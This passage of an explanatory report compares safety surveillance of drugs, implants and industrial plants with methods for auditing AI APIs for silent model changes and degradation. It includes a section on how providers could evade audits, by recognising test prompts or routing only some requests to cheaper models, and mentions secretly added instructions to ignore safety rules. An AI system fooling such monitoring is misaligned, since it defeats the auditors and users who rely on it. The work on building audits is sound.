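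The test gave a signal for four of the five known pairs, between 13 and 39 months after surveillance began, and none for the two controls. Rofecoxib was among the drugs studied. If an insurer had started watching it at launch, a delay in that range would have produced a signal between June 2000 and August 2002. Even the later date is two years before the withdrawal, but it comes after the label warning.

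These results are encouraging about missed harms but provide little evidence about false alarms. A method that wrongly flagged one harmless drug in three would still clear two controls 44% of the time. The researchers also knew which side effects to look for. A regulator looking for unknown side effects would have to test thousands of pairs of drugs and side effects, and some would cross the threshold by chance.

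Hindsight also affects an even earlier possible signal. *The Tell-Tale Heart* looked back at two Boston hospitals and found that heart attacks rose above the expected range in January 2000, eight months after the launch. Many things can change the number of heart attacks in a city, so a hospital that noticed the rise at the time would not have known to blame a painkiller. According to the paper, prospective use would require care over false positives and multiple testing.

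The manufacturer's own records would have helped too. Mount Sinai's *Trial Data Conclude That Cardiovascular Risks Associated with Vioxx Could Have Been Identified Sooner* describes a study that reached that conclusion from clinical trial data. The team wanted independent researchers to have access to such data alongside ordinary surveillance. Insurance records were a substitute that could be used without the company's permission.

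### A register of artificial hips

Australia's orthopaedic surgeons run a national registry of joint replacements. Hospitals send it details of nearly every operation, including the implant's model and the patient's age and sex. If the patient later needs a revision, a second operation to repair or replace the joint, the registry links that operation to the original implant. Its records therefore show how many hips of each model surgeons have put in, how long each has been in place and how many have failed.

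The registry automatically screens every model and flags it for review if its revision rate is more than twice that of comparable implants and the excess is unlikely to be due to chance. Suppose surgeons have fitted 500 hips of a new model, and the hips have been in place for an average of two years, which gives 1,000 hip-years. If comparable hips need 0.7 revisions per 100 hip-years, the registry would expect 7 revisions. If it counts 16, the rate is more than double, and chance alone would produce 16 or more only about once in 400 times. Surgeons then examine the flagged models and consider other explanations, such as an unusual group of patients.

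In 2007 this screening flagged the ASR, a metal-on-metal hip made by DePuy, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson. The company withdrew it from the Australian market in December 2009 and recalled it worldwide in August 2010, after registry data from England and Wales showed that about one in eight had needed revision within five years. By then surgeons had implanted roughly 93,000. De Steiger and colleagues (2011) found in the Australian data that 9.3% of ASR total hip replacements needed revision within five years, compared with 3.4% of other total hip replacements.

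The registry needed only a few years of data to detect the fault, but it had no power to take a hip implant off the market. The worldwide recall came about three years after the registry first flagged the implant.

### Green indicators at Davis-Besse

The Davis-Besse nuclear power plant in Ohio came close to a serious accident while its official indicators were green, the best rating. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees American reactors, assigns colour ratings on measures such as unplanned shutdowns, the availability of safety equipment and leakage of cooling water.

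In March 2002, workers repairing the lid of the reactor vessel found a pineapple-sized hole in it. Water containing boric acid had leaked through cracks in the nozzles that guide the control rods, and the acid had eaten through about six inches of steel. Only a stainless steel lining about three-eighths of an inch thick still held back the pressurised water inside.

The leakage indicator had missed this because it was far too coarse. The plant could lose up to one gallon of water a minute from unidentified leaks, and a crack that releases far less can still feed corrosion for years. The air monitors inside the building provided better evidence. Rust and boric acid clogged their filters so quickly that workers had to replace them every day or two instead of about once a month, but the workers treated this as a maintenance problem. The US Government Accountability Office reviewed the case in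 2004 and found that the NRC had regarded the plant as a good performer and had not recognised the importance of signs that its own staff knew about.

A comparison between similar reactors revealed a problem that Davis-Besse's own ratings had not. In early 2001, dangerous cracks were found in the same kind of nozzle at the Oconee plant in South Carolina, whose reactors have a similar design. The NRC then asked operators of vulnerable plants to inspect their nozzles by the end of the year. Davis-Besse's owner negotiated a delay until February 2002, and the inspection that followed led to the discovery.

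### Low injury rates at Texas City

On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers and injured about 180. Operators restarting a unit had overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The liquid escaped through an old vent stack and formed a cloud of vapour, which caught fire near temporary offices.

A year earlier the refinery had recorded its lowest injury rate ever. The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigated the explosion, concluded in 2007 that this figure had given BP a false picture of the danger. Injury rates mostly count frequent accidents such as falls, cuts and strained backs. The risk of an explosion doesn't affect the rate until one happens, so a refinery can lower its injury rate by improving ladders and gloves while its pressure vessels and alarms deteriorate.

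The same stack had already released flammable vapour eight times since 1994, and the liquid in the tower had risen too high during most start-ups in the previous five years. Counts of these events would have been more relevant because they measured the hazard itself. An outsider might have learned of some of the releases, but the liquid levels were in BP's operating records.

The injury rate also gave managers a number to improve. A target based on frequent minor accidents rewards managers for preventing those accidents, even if the main danger lies elsewhere. A falling injury rate at such a site is therefore weak evidence of safety for an outside auditor, though it may show where management has focused its attention.

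### Scoring hospitals in England

The Care Quality Commission (CQC) inspects hospitals in England but cannot visit them all often. In 2013 it introduced Intelligent Monitoring, which combined about 150 indicators for each NHS trust, an organisation that runs one or more public hospitals. The indicators included death rates, waiting times, and surveys of patients and staff. A trust received one point for each indicator outside its expected range, or two if the indicator was far outside. The CQC used the total to sort trusts into six bands of risk and decide which to inspect first.

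Griffiths and colleagues (2017), in *Intelligent Monitoring?*, compared the bands with the ratings that inspectors later gave the same trusts. They treated the three riskier bands as predictions of poor care and the other three as predictions of good care. These predictions were right for 47.6% of trusts, about the same as random guessing. Inspectors rated 43 trusts in the low-risk bands as needing improvement or worse.

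The system was only slightly better at finding the worst trusts. Of the 13 trusts that inspectors rated inadequate, only 6 had been in the highest-risk band. Griffiths and colleagues report an overall accuracy of 72.8% for that prediction. Their figures imply a sample of 103 trusts, and inadequate ones were so rare that predicting there were none would have been right 87% of the time. The figures also imply that 21 of the 27 trusts in the highest-risk band were false alarms.

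Some of the disagreement may come from the inspectors' ratings, since inspectors can also be wrong and their ratings cover things that are hard to count, such as leadership. But adding up many indicators can hide a serious problem in one of them. With 150 indicators of equal weight, a trust with one disastrous result and 149 normal ones would score 2 points out of a possible 300.

### What separated the two groups

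| Case | Who supplied the data | Comparison | What the indicator measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diesel cars | University researchers | The same cars in the laboratory; a third car | Nitrogen oxides from the exhaust |
| Rofecoxib, in hindsight | Health insurers | The expected number of cases | Heart attacks |
| ASR hip | Hospitals | Other hips | Repeat operations |
| Davis-Besse | The plant's operator | Fixed limits | Shutdowns, equipment, large leaks |
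| Texas City | The refinery's operator | Earlier years | Injuries of all kinds |
| English hospitals | Hospitals, national statistics, surveys | Other trusts | About 150 mixed measures |

The successful methods used data from someone other than the maker, compared the product with something similar, and measured the harm itself or something close to it. The last of these seems to matter most. Intelligent Monitoring had plenty of comparisons and some independent data, but it failed because a total across 150 indicators was too remote from the care that inspectors saw. Independent injury data would not have helped at Texas City either, because an outside body could have counted every injury correctly and still learned nothing about the tower.

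Auditors need a comparison group because a raw number rarely shows whether something is wrong. If one hip model has a revision rate of 9%, an auditor must know that the rate for other models is 3% to see that the problem is that model rather than hip surgery in general. The choice of comparison also matters. The first rofecoxib trial compared it with another active drug, which left room for the wrong explanation.

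Six well-known cases don't show that these conditions are always enough. People remember the ASR because the registry was right about it, and they pay less attention to the harmless products that similar methods flagged. The ICCT also caught the diesel cars partly by luck, since it had set out to find clean ones.

### What AI systems have and lack

An outside auditor with access to a chatbot can easily send it thousands of questions in a day, for much less than it costs to rent cars and drive them up a mountain. The diesel tests suggest that the questions should resemble ordinary use and that some should change regularly, because a product can pass a familiar test and behave differently elsewhere. But the answers don't show what happens to people who follow a chatbot's advice, and no registry records those outcomes.

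The system's task determines whether an auditor can measure something close to the hazard. A hospital can count the sepsis patients whom a warning system missed. A general-purpose chatbot may help one user with a tax return and another with a drug dose, and no single outcome covers both. An auditor can avoid the CQC's mistake by measuring one specific harm, such as how often the chatbot recommends a dangerous combination of medicines, rather than overall quality.

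When testing a model, auditors can use other companies' models as a comparison group by asking them all the same questions. Comparison groups are harder to find among users. Patients with the ASR hip could be compared with patients who had other hip implants over the same period, but a provider can replace a chatbot's model for everyone in the same week. Auditors can then only compare users before and after the change, and news, school holidays or a change in the users themselves could explain any difference. Epic's sepsis model was an exception, because researchers could score the same patients with its old and new versions. Auditors can make a similar comparison when a provider keeps an older version available through its API.

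Outside auditors mostly don't know how often an AI system is used. Companies may announce how many people use a chatbot, but an auditor who wants the rate of bad medical advice needs the number of medical conversations. The PRR partly avoids this problem because it needs only reports. Someone would have to collect complaints about many AI products in one place, sort them into common categories and record which product each one concerns. Regulators already gather reports on AI medical devices and driverless cars, so those products are further along than chatbots. Even a good reporting system would share the weakness that rofecoxib exposed. Users are likely to report an answer that is bizarre or offensive, but they may never notice one that is plausible and wrong.

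The most serious difference is that the model behind an AI product can change while the product's name stays the same. A hip implant has a catalogue number and stays the same while it is in the patient, and a drug contains the same molecule in 2004 as it did in 1999. Investigators can therefore add up the failures of thousands of identical hips until a pattern appears. DeepSeek put ten releases behind one product name in nineteen months. If its users had reported problems as slowly as the insurance records revealed side effects, even the fastest signal, at 13 months, would have mixed together about seven models. An auditor would not know which model caused the problems, and that model might already be gone.

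## How can an auditor tell that a model has been changed?

A chatbot's answers vary from one request to the next even when the system hasn't changed, so an auditor who repeats a test panel and gets different answers can't conclude from that alone that the model has been replaced.

Language models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step the model gives every token a probability, and the system usually picks the next one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called the temperature controls how random the choice is. The servers also add some noise, because they process many users' requests together and the size of the batch slightly affects the arithmetic. Since an unchanged model can give different answers to the same prompt, an auditor has to collect two sets of answers and use a two-sample test to judge whether both could have come from the same probabilities.

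Suppose an auditor asks a chatbot 50 times in March and 50 times in June to pick a number from 1 to 10. It picks 7 in 40 of the March trials but only 22 of the June trials. If nothing had changed, the best estimate of the rate of sevens would be 62 out of 100, so the auditor would expect about 31 each month. A gap this wide would occur by chance in about one of every 5,000 such comparisons, so it is evidence that the chatbot has changed.

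Two numbers describe how good such a test is. The significance level is the rate of false alarms that the auditor accepts, usually 5%. The power is the chance that the test detects a real change.

Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, used questions of this kind to test relays, which are companies that resell access to other companies' models. They asked a relay to make each of five simple choices 50 times, then compared its replies with 1,000 stored replies per question from a source they trusted, usually the developer's own service. They tried the test on 16 models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, substituting each model for each of the others. For the four models whose costs they studied, more than 99.5% of the test's verdicts were correct, and one audit cost 0.3 to 4.8 cents. An auditor looking for drift could store a service's replies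 this month and repeat the questions next month. But replacing a whole model is a large change, and providers also make much smaller ones.

### Comparing whole answers

Counting replies doesn't work for ordinary text, because two answers of 50 tokens are almost never identical. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, count instead how many positions in two answers hold the same token. They average this count over pairs of answers from the first sample (A), over pairs from the second (B), and over pairs with one answer from each. The three averages give the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of how far apart the two samples are:

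MMD² = (average match within A) + (average match within B) − 2 × (average match between A and B)

If two answers from the same sample match at 30 positions on average, and two answers from different samples match at 24, the result is 30 + 30 − (2 × 24) = 12. If the system had not changed, answers would match about as well across the samples as within them, and the result would be close to 0.

To judge whether 12 is large, the auditor can use a permutation test, which involves shuffling all the answers together, dealing them into two random piles and calculating the MMD again. Repeating this 1,000 times shows what values chance alone produces. If only three shuffles reach 12, the probability of a value that large without a real change is about 0.3%. The test requires no assumption about how the answers are distributed.

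Gao and colleagues asked models to continue 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles, ten times each. At a 5% significance level, the test had a median power of 77.4% against models that they had stored at lower precision or given a watermark, a statistical pattern that marks text as machine-made. It was much weaker against the mildest loss of precision. It also detected extra training on computer code more than half the time, although the fragments had nothing to do with code. Detecting changes unrelated to the prompts helps an auditor, who usually can't guess what a provider has changed.

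In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues ran the test on 31 commercial endpoints (addresses at which a provider serves a particular model). Each served one of four Llama models. Meta publishes the weights of these models, so they could compare each endpoint with the original. Eleven differed. A 5% false alarm rate would account for only one or two. Some differed from Meta's version more than an entirely different model would have. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

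The providers have had two years to change their services since, so the figure of 11 in 31 can't be used to estimate how common such differences are today. It also comes from comparing endpoints with a published original, which doesn't show when they began to differ. To find that out, the auditor has to use the endpoint's own earlier answers as the first sample.

### Reading the probabilities directly

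If a model's chance of starting with "yes" falls from 60% to 55%, an auditor who sees only the answers needs well over a thousand from both before and after the change to detect it reliably. Some APIs also return the probabilities of the most likely tokens, as logarithms. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) uses these numbers in a test that costs far less to run.

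The auditor sends the single letter "x", asks for one token in reply, and records the log probabilities of the top 5 to 20 candidates. These values fluctuate a little because of the noise on the servers, so the auditor repeats the request and averages the values for each token. The test statistic *S* is the average distance between the earlier and later averages over all *n* tokens:

*S* = (1/*n*) × Σ |earlier average − later average|

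If the averages for three tokens have moved by 0.15, 0.30 and 0.45, *S* is 0.30. A permutation test then shows how often a value that high would occur by chance.

To compare methods, Chauvin and colleagues made 290 altered copies of five small open models. They retrained some copies on 1 to 512 examples and altered others by deleting weights or adding random noise to them. The AUC below, also used for the sepsis models, is here the chance that a method gives a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one. The costs assume one reading an hour for a year at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices.

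| Method | AUC (95% interval) | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 (0.864–0.958) | $0.14 |
| 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 0.878 (0.802–0.944) | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 (0.612–0.731) | $146 |

The intervals for log-probability tracking and the algebra questions overlap, so log-probability tracking may be no more accurate overall, but it was much more sensitive to deleted weights. It could reliably detect the deletion of one weight in 1,024, while the algebra questions could do so only when one in 16 was deleted, and Model Equality Testing only when half were. The difference in cost is also clear. The largest model in the comparison had 8 billion parameters, which is small for a commercial system.

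#### Four months of hourly readings

Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 live endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. They compared each run of 24 readings with the 24 before it, and flagged a change only if *S* was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and also large in absolute terms. With 24 comparisons a day, a 5% significance level would have produced more than one false alarm per endpoint per day. Because each run spans 24 hours, a sudden change has its full effect on *S* after about a day. This delay is much shorter than the 13 months or more that detection took for medicines using insurance records.

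They flagged 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Two of these appeared on both the free and paid versions of the same model, so there may have been only 35 separate changes. All but three of the suspected changes were to models with published weights, where customers might expect the most stability. They flagged none on the 19 OpenAI endpoints.

No provider confirmed any of the 37 signals. Chauvin and colleagues had asked several providers about earlier suspected changes. Two did not reply and two declined to give details, although one of these, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly. The strict threshold makes random noise an unlikely explanation for most of the signals, but it will also have hidden many small changes. Without confirmation, nobody can calculate the rate of false alarms.

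The main obstacle is access to log probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues sent requests to every endpoint on OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 60 providers. Of the 710 that answered, only 164 (23%) returned log probabilities. Providers can also make the method more expensive. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter. At the prices in the table, that raises the yearly cost from $0.14 to about $1.70. This is still cheap, but if a provider stops returning log probabilities, auditors can no longer monitor its models with this method.

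### Questions on a knife edge

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a later method, Black-Box Border Input Tracking (B3IT), that needs only the model's output text. The method looks for "border inputs", prompts for which a model has two equally likely first tokens.

A model gives each token a score, and the system turns the scores into probabilities. If two tokens lead with scores *z*₁ and *z*₂, and the temperature is *T*, the first has a probability of

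1 / (1 + e^(−(*z*₁ − *z*₂)/*T*))

At a temperature of 0.01, two tokens with tied scores each have a probability of 50%. If a small change to the model raises one token's score by 0.05, its probability rises to 99.3%, and an auditor can see the difference in a handful of answers. If that token had already been ahead by a full point, its probability would be almost 100% before and after the change, and the auditor would see no difference. Chauvin and colleagues prove more generally that, as the temperature approaches zero, almost any change becomes easy to detect from a prompt with a tie, but changes become almost impossible to detect from a prompt with one leading token.

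Exact ties between a model's top-scoring tokens should almost never happen, but computers round the scores and servers add noise, so near-ties behave like ties. To find them, the auditor sends very short prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps those that produce more than one first token. This worked on 78% of the 131 endpoints tested. The sample excluded endpoints that cost more than $0.50 per million tokens on average, so the result is weak evidence about the most expensive models.

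For monitoring, they collected 50 reference answers to each of five border inputs, then took three new answers to each at every check. With only three answers, all three will be the same a quarter of the time even if a tie is intact. They therefore averaged the results over the five inputs and, on live services, counted a change only if the shift lasted at least four days, which makes detection slower.

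In the laboratory, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9 at $2.20 a year. The next best text-only method, a version of Model Equality Testing at temperature zero, reached 0.61 at a similar cost and 0.88 for $67. On live services, B3IT detected lasting changes on eight of 53 endpoints over 23 days. Together AI confirmed one of the eight in its public changelog, which records that on 29 January the provider redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to a different one with 14 billion. That confirmation is better evidence than anything in the earlier four months of readings, though replacing a whole model is one of the easiest changes to detect.

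### If the provider wants to hide the change

All these tests work best when the provider isn't trying to defeat them. A provider could recognise an auditor's questions, as Volkswagen's software recognised emissions tests. If a provider receives the letter "x" every hour from the same account, it could easily send those requests to the old model and everyone else's to the new one.

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, studied this tactic and a simpler one, in which the provider sends a random share of requests to the cheaper model. Mixing is hard to detect because the MMD² shrinks with the square of the share of requests affected. If a full replacement gives a value of 12, replacing 16% of the answers gives 12 × 0.16², or about 0.3, which an auditor could easily mistake for noise. Partial changes can also happen by accident. In 2025, infrastructure faults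 at Anthropic degraded the responses to up to 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 and went unnoticed for weeks.

Cai and colleagues found text-only methods weak even without mixing. The classifiers they trained to tell a model's answers from those of a lower-precision copy were right about half the time, no better than guessing. Asking a model to identify itself revealed at most its family and developer. In their trials on smaller models, Model Equality Testing had a power below 20% and usually close to 5%, which is no better than chance at a 5% significance level. Gao and colleagues had reported much better results, so an auditor should measure the test's power on the model in question before treating a negative result as evidence of stability.

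Cai and colleagues conclude that tests of text alone are limited against subtle or evasive substitution, and that log probabilities are stronger evidence where the provider returns them. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, go slightly further than the original when they summarise it as finding software-only methods unreliable against subtle substitutions. B3IT, which tests only text, has since detected a model that had trained on a single extra example, which weakens the objection about subtle changes. It does not address evasion, because a provider could recognise its odd, repeated prompts. Cai and colleagues see more promise in secure hardware that certifies which model produced an answer, but the provider would have to install it.

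#### Hiding the test among ordinary questions

The rank-based uniformity test (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025, *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*) makes an audit harder to recognise by using 100 questions from real conversations and sending each only once. For each question, the auditor also generates 100 answers with their own copy of the model, then ranks the provider's answer among them by how predictable its tokens are to that copy. If the provider runs the same model, each of its answers is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, so about ten of the provider's 100 answers should land in the top tenth. If the answers cluster at one end, the provider may be running a different model.

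*DiFR* (2025) notes that Model Equality Testing needs only text samples from the reference model and the model being tested, while the rank-based test needs the reference model's internal probabilities. An auditor using the rank-based test must therefore have a copy of the reference model's weights, so the test can't be used for closed models such as GPT and Claude.

Zhu and colleagues measured the test's power with the provider diverting anywhere from none to all of its requests, then averaged the results. The average was at least 0.86 when the provider had secretly added instructions to ignore safety rules. It was between 0.39 and 0.64 for models that used only 4 bits per weight, and at most 0.13 for 8-bit versions, so the test mostly misses this milder form of cost-cutting. They did not try the test against a provider that knows how it works.

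### Tying a change to a version

Once an auditor has a signal, they need to find out which version was running before and whether the published safety results still apply. Providers' documents are little help with this. Abraham and Bucknall scored nine companies out of 37 on practices such as stable version names, change logs and safety results that refer to a specific version. The average was 16.4, and scores ranged from 8 for Meta to 23 for OpenAI. With only one rater, gaps of a few points between companies mean little. The paper also gives the number of companies that document changes in behaviour as three in one place and four in another.

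None of the nine lets an outsider match a model to its published evaluation. For example, OpenAI's safety report for GPT-5 gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while the API offers dated versions such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07", and the report doesn't connect the two. Chatbot apps are even harder to match, because none of the seven companies that run both an app and an API discloses which dated version the app uses. A test through the API may therefore not apply to what the public sees. The hosting company Replicate shows that a better system is feasible by labeling each version with a code computed from the version's contents, which lets an auditor check later that nothing has changed.

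OpenAI attached a label called the system fingerprint to each answer, and its documentation advised developers to treat a new label as a sign that the underlying system had changed. Ristea and Mavroudis sent the same request to six OpenAI model names 69,600 times between March and May 2026. Each name returned between 37 and 223 different labels, and the most common label never appeared on more than 19% of a model's answers. Even dated versions, which are supposed to stay fixed, varied this much. An auditor who followed OpenAI's advice would have had frequent false alarms. OpenAI has since marked the label as obsolete and left it out of its newer API.

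Contracts are another obstacle. Of the six companies whose terms may discourage testing, only Cohere explicitly bans benchmarking. The other five (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI) have broader clauses about competing products, which they could interpret as covering an audit. In July 2025, Anthropic used such a clause to cut off OpenAI's access to its API, and press reports listed benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns. A university or regulator might be less likely to lose access because, unlike OpenAI, it isn't a direct competitor, but a monitoring programme that sends requests every hour depends on keeping its account.

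### Harmless changes and untouched models

A signal can be correct even when the change makes no difference to users. When Zhu and colleagues tested a Mistral model on a Hugging Face service, Model Equality Testing gave a signal every time because the service dropped the space at the start of each answer. After they put the space back, the rate fell to 21%. One of the 37 changes in the four-month study was probably also trivial, since the tokens had changed but their probabilities had not. Miao and colleagues found that different settings or background instructions can set off their test while the model stays the same. Those instructions may affect users a great deal or not at all, so an auditor needs to measure quality separately.

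The cheapest tests cover very little of a system's behaviour. A provider could shorten its answers at busy times without changing the first token of each. A stricter filter on medical questions would leave the reply to the prompt "x" unchanged, so an auditor who cares about medical advice has to include medical questions, which costs more.

Test questions can't reveal drift that occurs without a change to the system, no matter which questions an auditor chooses. If an auditor had given Epic's sepsis model the same invented patients every week in early 2020, the scores would have stayed the same even as alerts in real hospitals increased.

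## How can an auditor show that a system has got worse?

A change in a model's answers may be an improvement. To show that the model has got worse, an auditor needs questions with known right answers and a rule, chosen in advance, for deciding when a lower score is unlikely to be due to chance. In 2023, a widely shared claim that GPT-4 had got worse was disputed because of the questions used to test it.

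### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

In the summer of 2023, OpenAI offered the March and June versions of GPT-4 through its API. Three researchers asked both versions whether each of 500 numbers was prime. The March version was right 97.6% of the time and the June version 2.4%, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*. Many users already suspected OpenAI of weakening GPT-4 to save money, which the company denied, and the result seemed to prove them right.

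But all 500 numbers in that test were prime. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) gave the same two versions 500 composite (non-prime) numbers. The March version called nearly all of them prime, and the June version called nearly all of them composite. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that neither version could tell the difference. Each version guessed the same answer almost every time, and that answer changed from prime in March to composite in June.

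Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT’s Behavior Changing over Time?*, then published a revised test with 500 primes and 500 composites.

| GPT-4 version | Primes it called prime | Composites it called prime | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 97.6% | 29.4% | 84.0% |
| June 2023 | 2.4% | 0.2% | 51.1% |

A model that can recognise primes will label primes as prime much more often than it labels composites as prime. The gap between these rates was 68 percentage points in March and 2 in June, so on this test the March version had some ability and the June version had almost none. Narayanan and Kapoor had found no such ability in either version.

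The choice of composites probably explains the disagreement. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000. About two-thirds of those end in an even digit or a 5, so the last digit alone shows that they aren't prime. Narayanan and Kapoor left out every number with a factor below 30. The March version got 70% of Chen and colleagues' composites right, roughly what it would have scored by calling numbers with those endings composite and all others prime. The totals can't prove that it did this, but Chen and colleagues released all the answers, so anyone can check.

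The prompt's instruction to think step by step also affected the result. The March version's answers averaged 638 characters, while the June version did not follow the instruction and its answers averaged 4. When Chen and colleagues removed the instruction, accuracy was 59.6% in March and 51.0% in June, a fall of 9 points instead of 33. Narayanan and Kapoor doubted that the March version had done the calculations, because it tended to list the possible divisors without dividing by any of them. Chen and colleagues examined eight of its answers, too few to settle the question, and found the reasoning mostly sound apart from some arithmetic mistakes.

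Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a model's capability, which they say comes from months of initial training, from its behaviour, which cheaper and more frequent fine-tuning can change. A panel with one fixed wording can show that a model now handles that wording worse. To show that the model has lost an ability, an auditor would have to test several wordings and compare the best results of each version. Users may not care about this difference. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that a company has a problem if it has built software around a prompt that stops working, even if another prompt would still work.

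### Building a better panel

The right answers should be balanced, so that a model can't raise its score by giving the same answer every time. If a panel asks whether combinations of medicines are dangerous, about half the combinations should be safe. Otherwise a model that starts warning against everything will seem to have become better at spotting danger. The auditor should report results separately for the safe and dangerous combinations, and check that no superficial clue distinguishes the two groups.

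Auditors need to score formatting separately from the quality of the code. Chen and colleagues also gave GPT-4 50 programming problems and counted how many answers a computer could run without editing. The share fell from 52% to 10%. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the June version had begun to add text around its code, which made an answer fail even if the code itself was good. This change causes problems for software that feeds the answers straight into another program, but it isn't evidence that GPT-4 got worse at programming.

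Because both versions answer the same questions in a panel, an auditor can count how many answers changed in each direction. GPT-4's score on 340 questions from the American medical licensing exam fell from 86.6% to 82.1%, a net loss of about 15 questions. If each version had answered a different set of questions, chance would produce a gap at least that wide about one time in 10. But if 20 answers went from right to wrong and 5 from wrong to right, chance would produce a split at least that uneven only about one time in 250. If 60 answers got worse and 45 got better, the net loss would also be 15 questions, but chance would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in 6.

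The auditor should keep some of the questions unpublished, because a model that has trained on the test questions may score higher, which can hide a decline. In a talk, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) listed this problem, called contamination, among the hard problems of testing language models. The provider still receives every question the auditor sends, so the auditor can also replace some of them regularly. The new questions may be harder than the old. If the provider still offers an older dated version, the auditor can put the new questions to both that version and the current one to measure the difference in difficulty.

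### Counting refusals and errors separately

When a model answers fewer questions, it may be getting worse or more careful. Between March and June 2023, GPT-4 went from directly answering 21% of a set of 100 sensitive questions, such as how to make money by breaking the law, to answering 5%. On an opinion survey, the share it answered directly fell from 97.6% to 23.4%. Few people would say the first change made the model worse, and the second matters mainly to those who use the model to simulate surveys. A single score that counted every refusal as a mistake would have shown both as large declines.

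The company NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, has audited leading chatbots monthly since July 2024. It asks them about false claims in the news and counts how often they repeat the claim, give no answer or correctly debunk it. NewsGuard's *August 2024 -- AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2024) and two later rounds give these results:

| Round | Repeated the claim | No answer | Debunked it |
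|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% |

NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) compares the two August rounds. The share of false answers rose from 18% to 35%, but the share of claims that the chatbots debunked also rose, from 51% to 65%. NewsGuard links both increases to live web search, because the chatbots stopped declining questions once they could look things up. Non-responses fell from 31% to zero, which in effect added 14 points to correct answers and 17 to false ones. Among answered questions alone, the error rate still rose, from 26% (18 out of 69) to 35%.

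For an auditor concerned about misinformation, the rise in false answers matters most, since someone who gets no answer can look elsewhere. But NewsGuard's questions change with the news, which makes a trend hard to establish. For the June 2025 round, for example, NewsGuard (2025) selected claims that had spread online that month. The rate of false answers was 20% in NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) and 35% a month later. Measured from August 2024, the rise was therefore 2 points by July 2025 and 17 points by August 2025. The chatbots may have changed in those few weeks, or the August 2025 claims may have been harder. NewsGuard could distinguish between these explanations by repeating some old claims in every round.

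### Fifty coding tasks a day

MarginLab, which describes itself as independent of the AI developers, runs a fixed test every day on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. According to *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift*, the test uses 50 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark in which a model must change existing software so that the code passes a set of tests. MarginLab started the tracker after Anthropic published an account of its 2025 infrastructure faults.

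In late January 2026, the tracker showed a pass rate of 54% over the previous month's 655 runs, against a baseline of 58%. In *Claude Code daily benchmarks for degradation tracking*, the Hacker News user qwesr123 described the drop as statistically significant. With a single day's 50 tasks, the pass rate would have had to fall by about 14 points, from 29 passes to 22, to be significant.

The monthly result is borderline. If the true baseline was exactly 58%, chance would produce a gap of at least 4 points over 655 runs about 4% of the time. But the baseline is also measured, and if it came from another 655 runs, chance would produce that gap about 14% of the time, so most statisticians would not call the gap significant.

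A co-author of SWE-bench, the benchmark SWE-Bench Pro is named after, criticised MarginLab's sample of 50 tasks a day as too small. He recommended running 300 tasks five or ten times a day, and warned that overloaded servers could change the score. Others replied that a tracker should count the effects of overloaded servers because users suffer from them too. The larger sample would lower the daily threshold to about 2 or 2.5 points. MarginLab put the API price of its 50 daily tasks at $100 to $150, so 1,500 to 3,000 runs would cost $3,000 to $9,000 a day.

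MarginLab could detect smaller drops with the runs it already has. Its threshold is calculated as if every run had the same 50% to 60% chance of passing, but some tasks are easy and others nearly impossible. Suppose Claude Code usually passes 25 of the tasks 90% of the time and the other 25 only 20% of the time. The average is still 55%, but the score varies less from day to day than it would if every task had a 55% chance, so a fall of about 10 points would be statistically significant, rather than 14. An auditor who keeps a record for each task can use this lower threshold.

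The tasks themselves may be faulty. When OpenAI audited the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro, human reviewers identified 249 as broken. The best models pass 80.3% of the tasks, more than the 66% that the reviewers left unchallenged, so they must pass some of the broken ones. A task can't reveal a decline if a model passes or fails it regardless of the quality of its work. MarginLab selects its own subset, which may contain fewer such tasks.

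After the January result, a member of the Claude Code team wrote that Anthropic had introduced a fault on 26 January and reversed it on 28 January. The fault was in the harness, the program that gives the model its tools and instructions. It probably doesn't explain all of the month's decline, because those three days account for only about 150 of the 655 runs. To lower the monthly average by 4 points on their own, those runs would have needed a pass rate of about 40%. The fault, chance and some other change may each have contributed. Feedbagel's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro* notes that MarginLab always installs the latest release of Claude Code, so a change in its score could come from either the model or the harness.

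### Adding up small pieces of evidence

A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart lets an auditor combine evidence from successive days instead of judging each day separately. Factories have used these charts since the 1950s to detect small, lasting faults on production lines.

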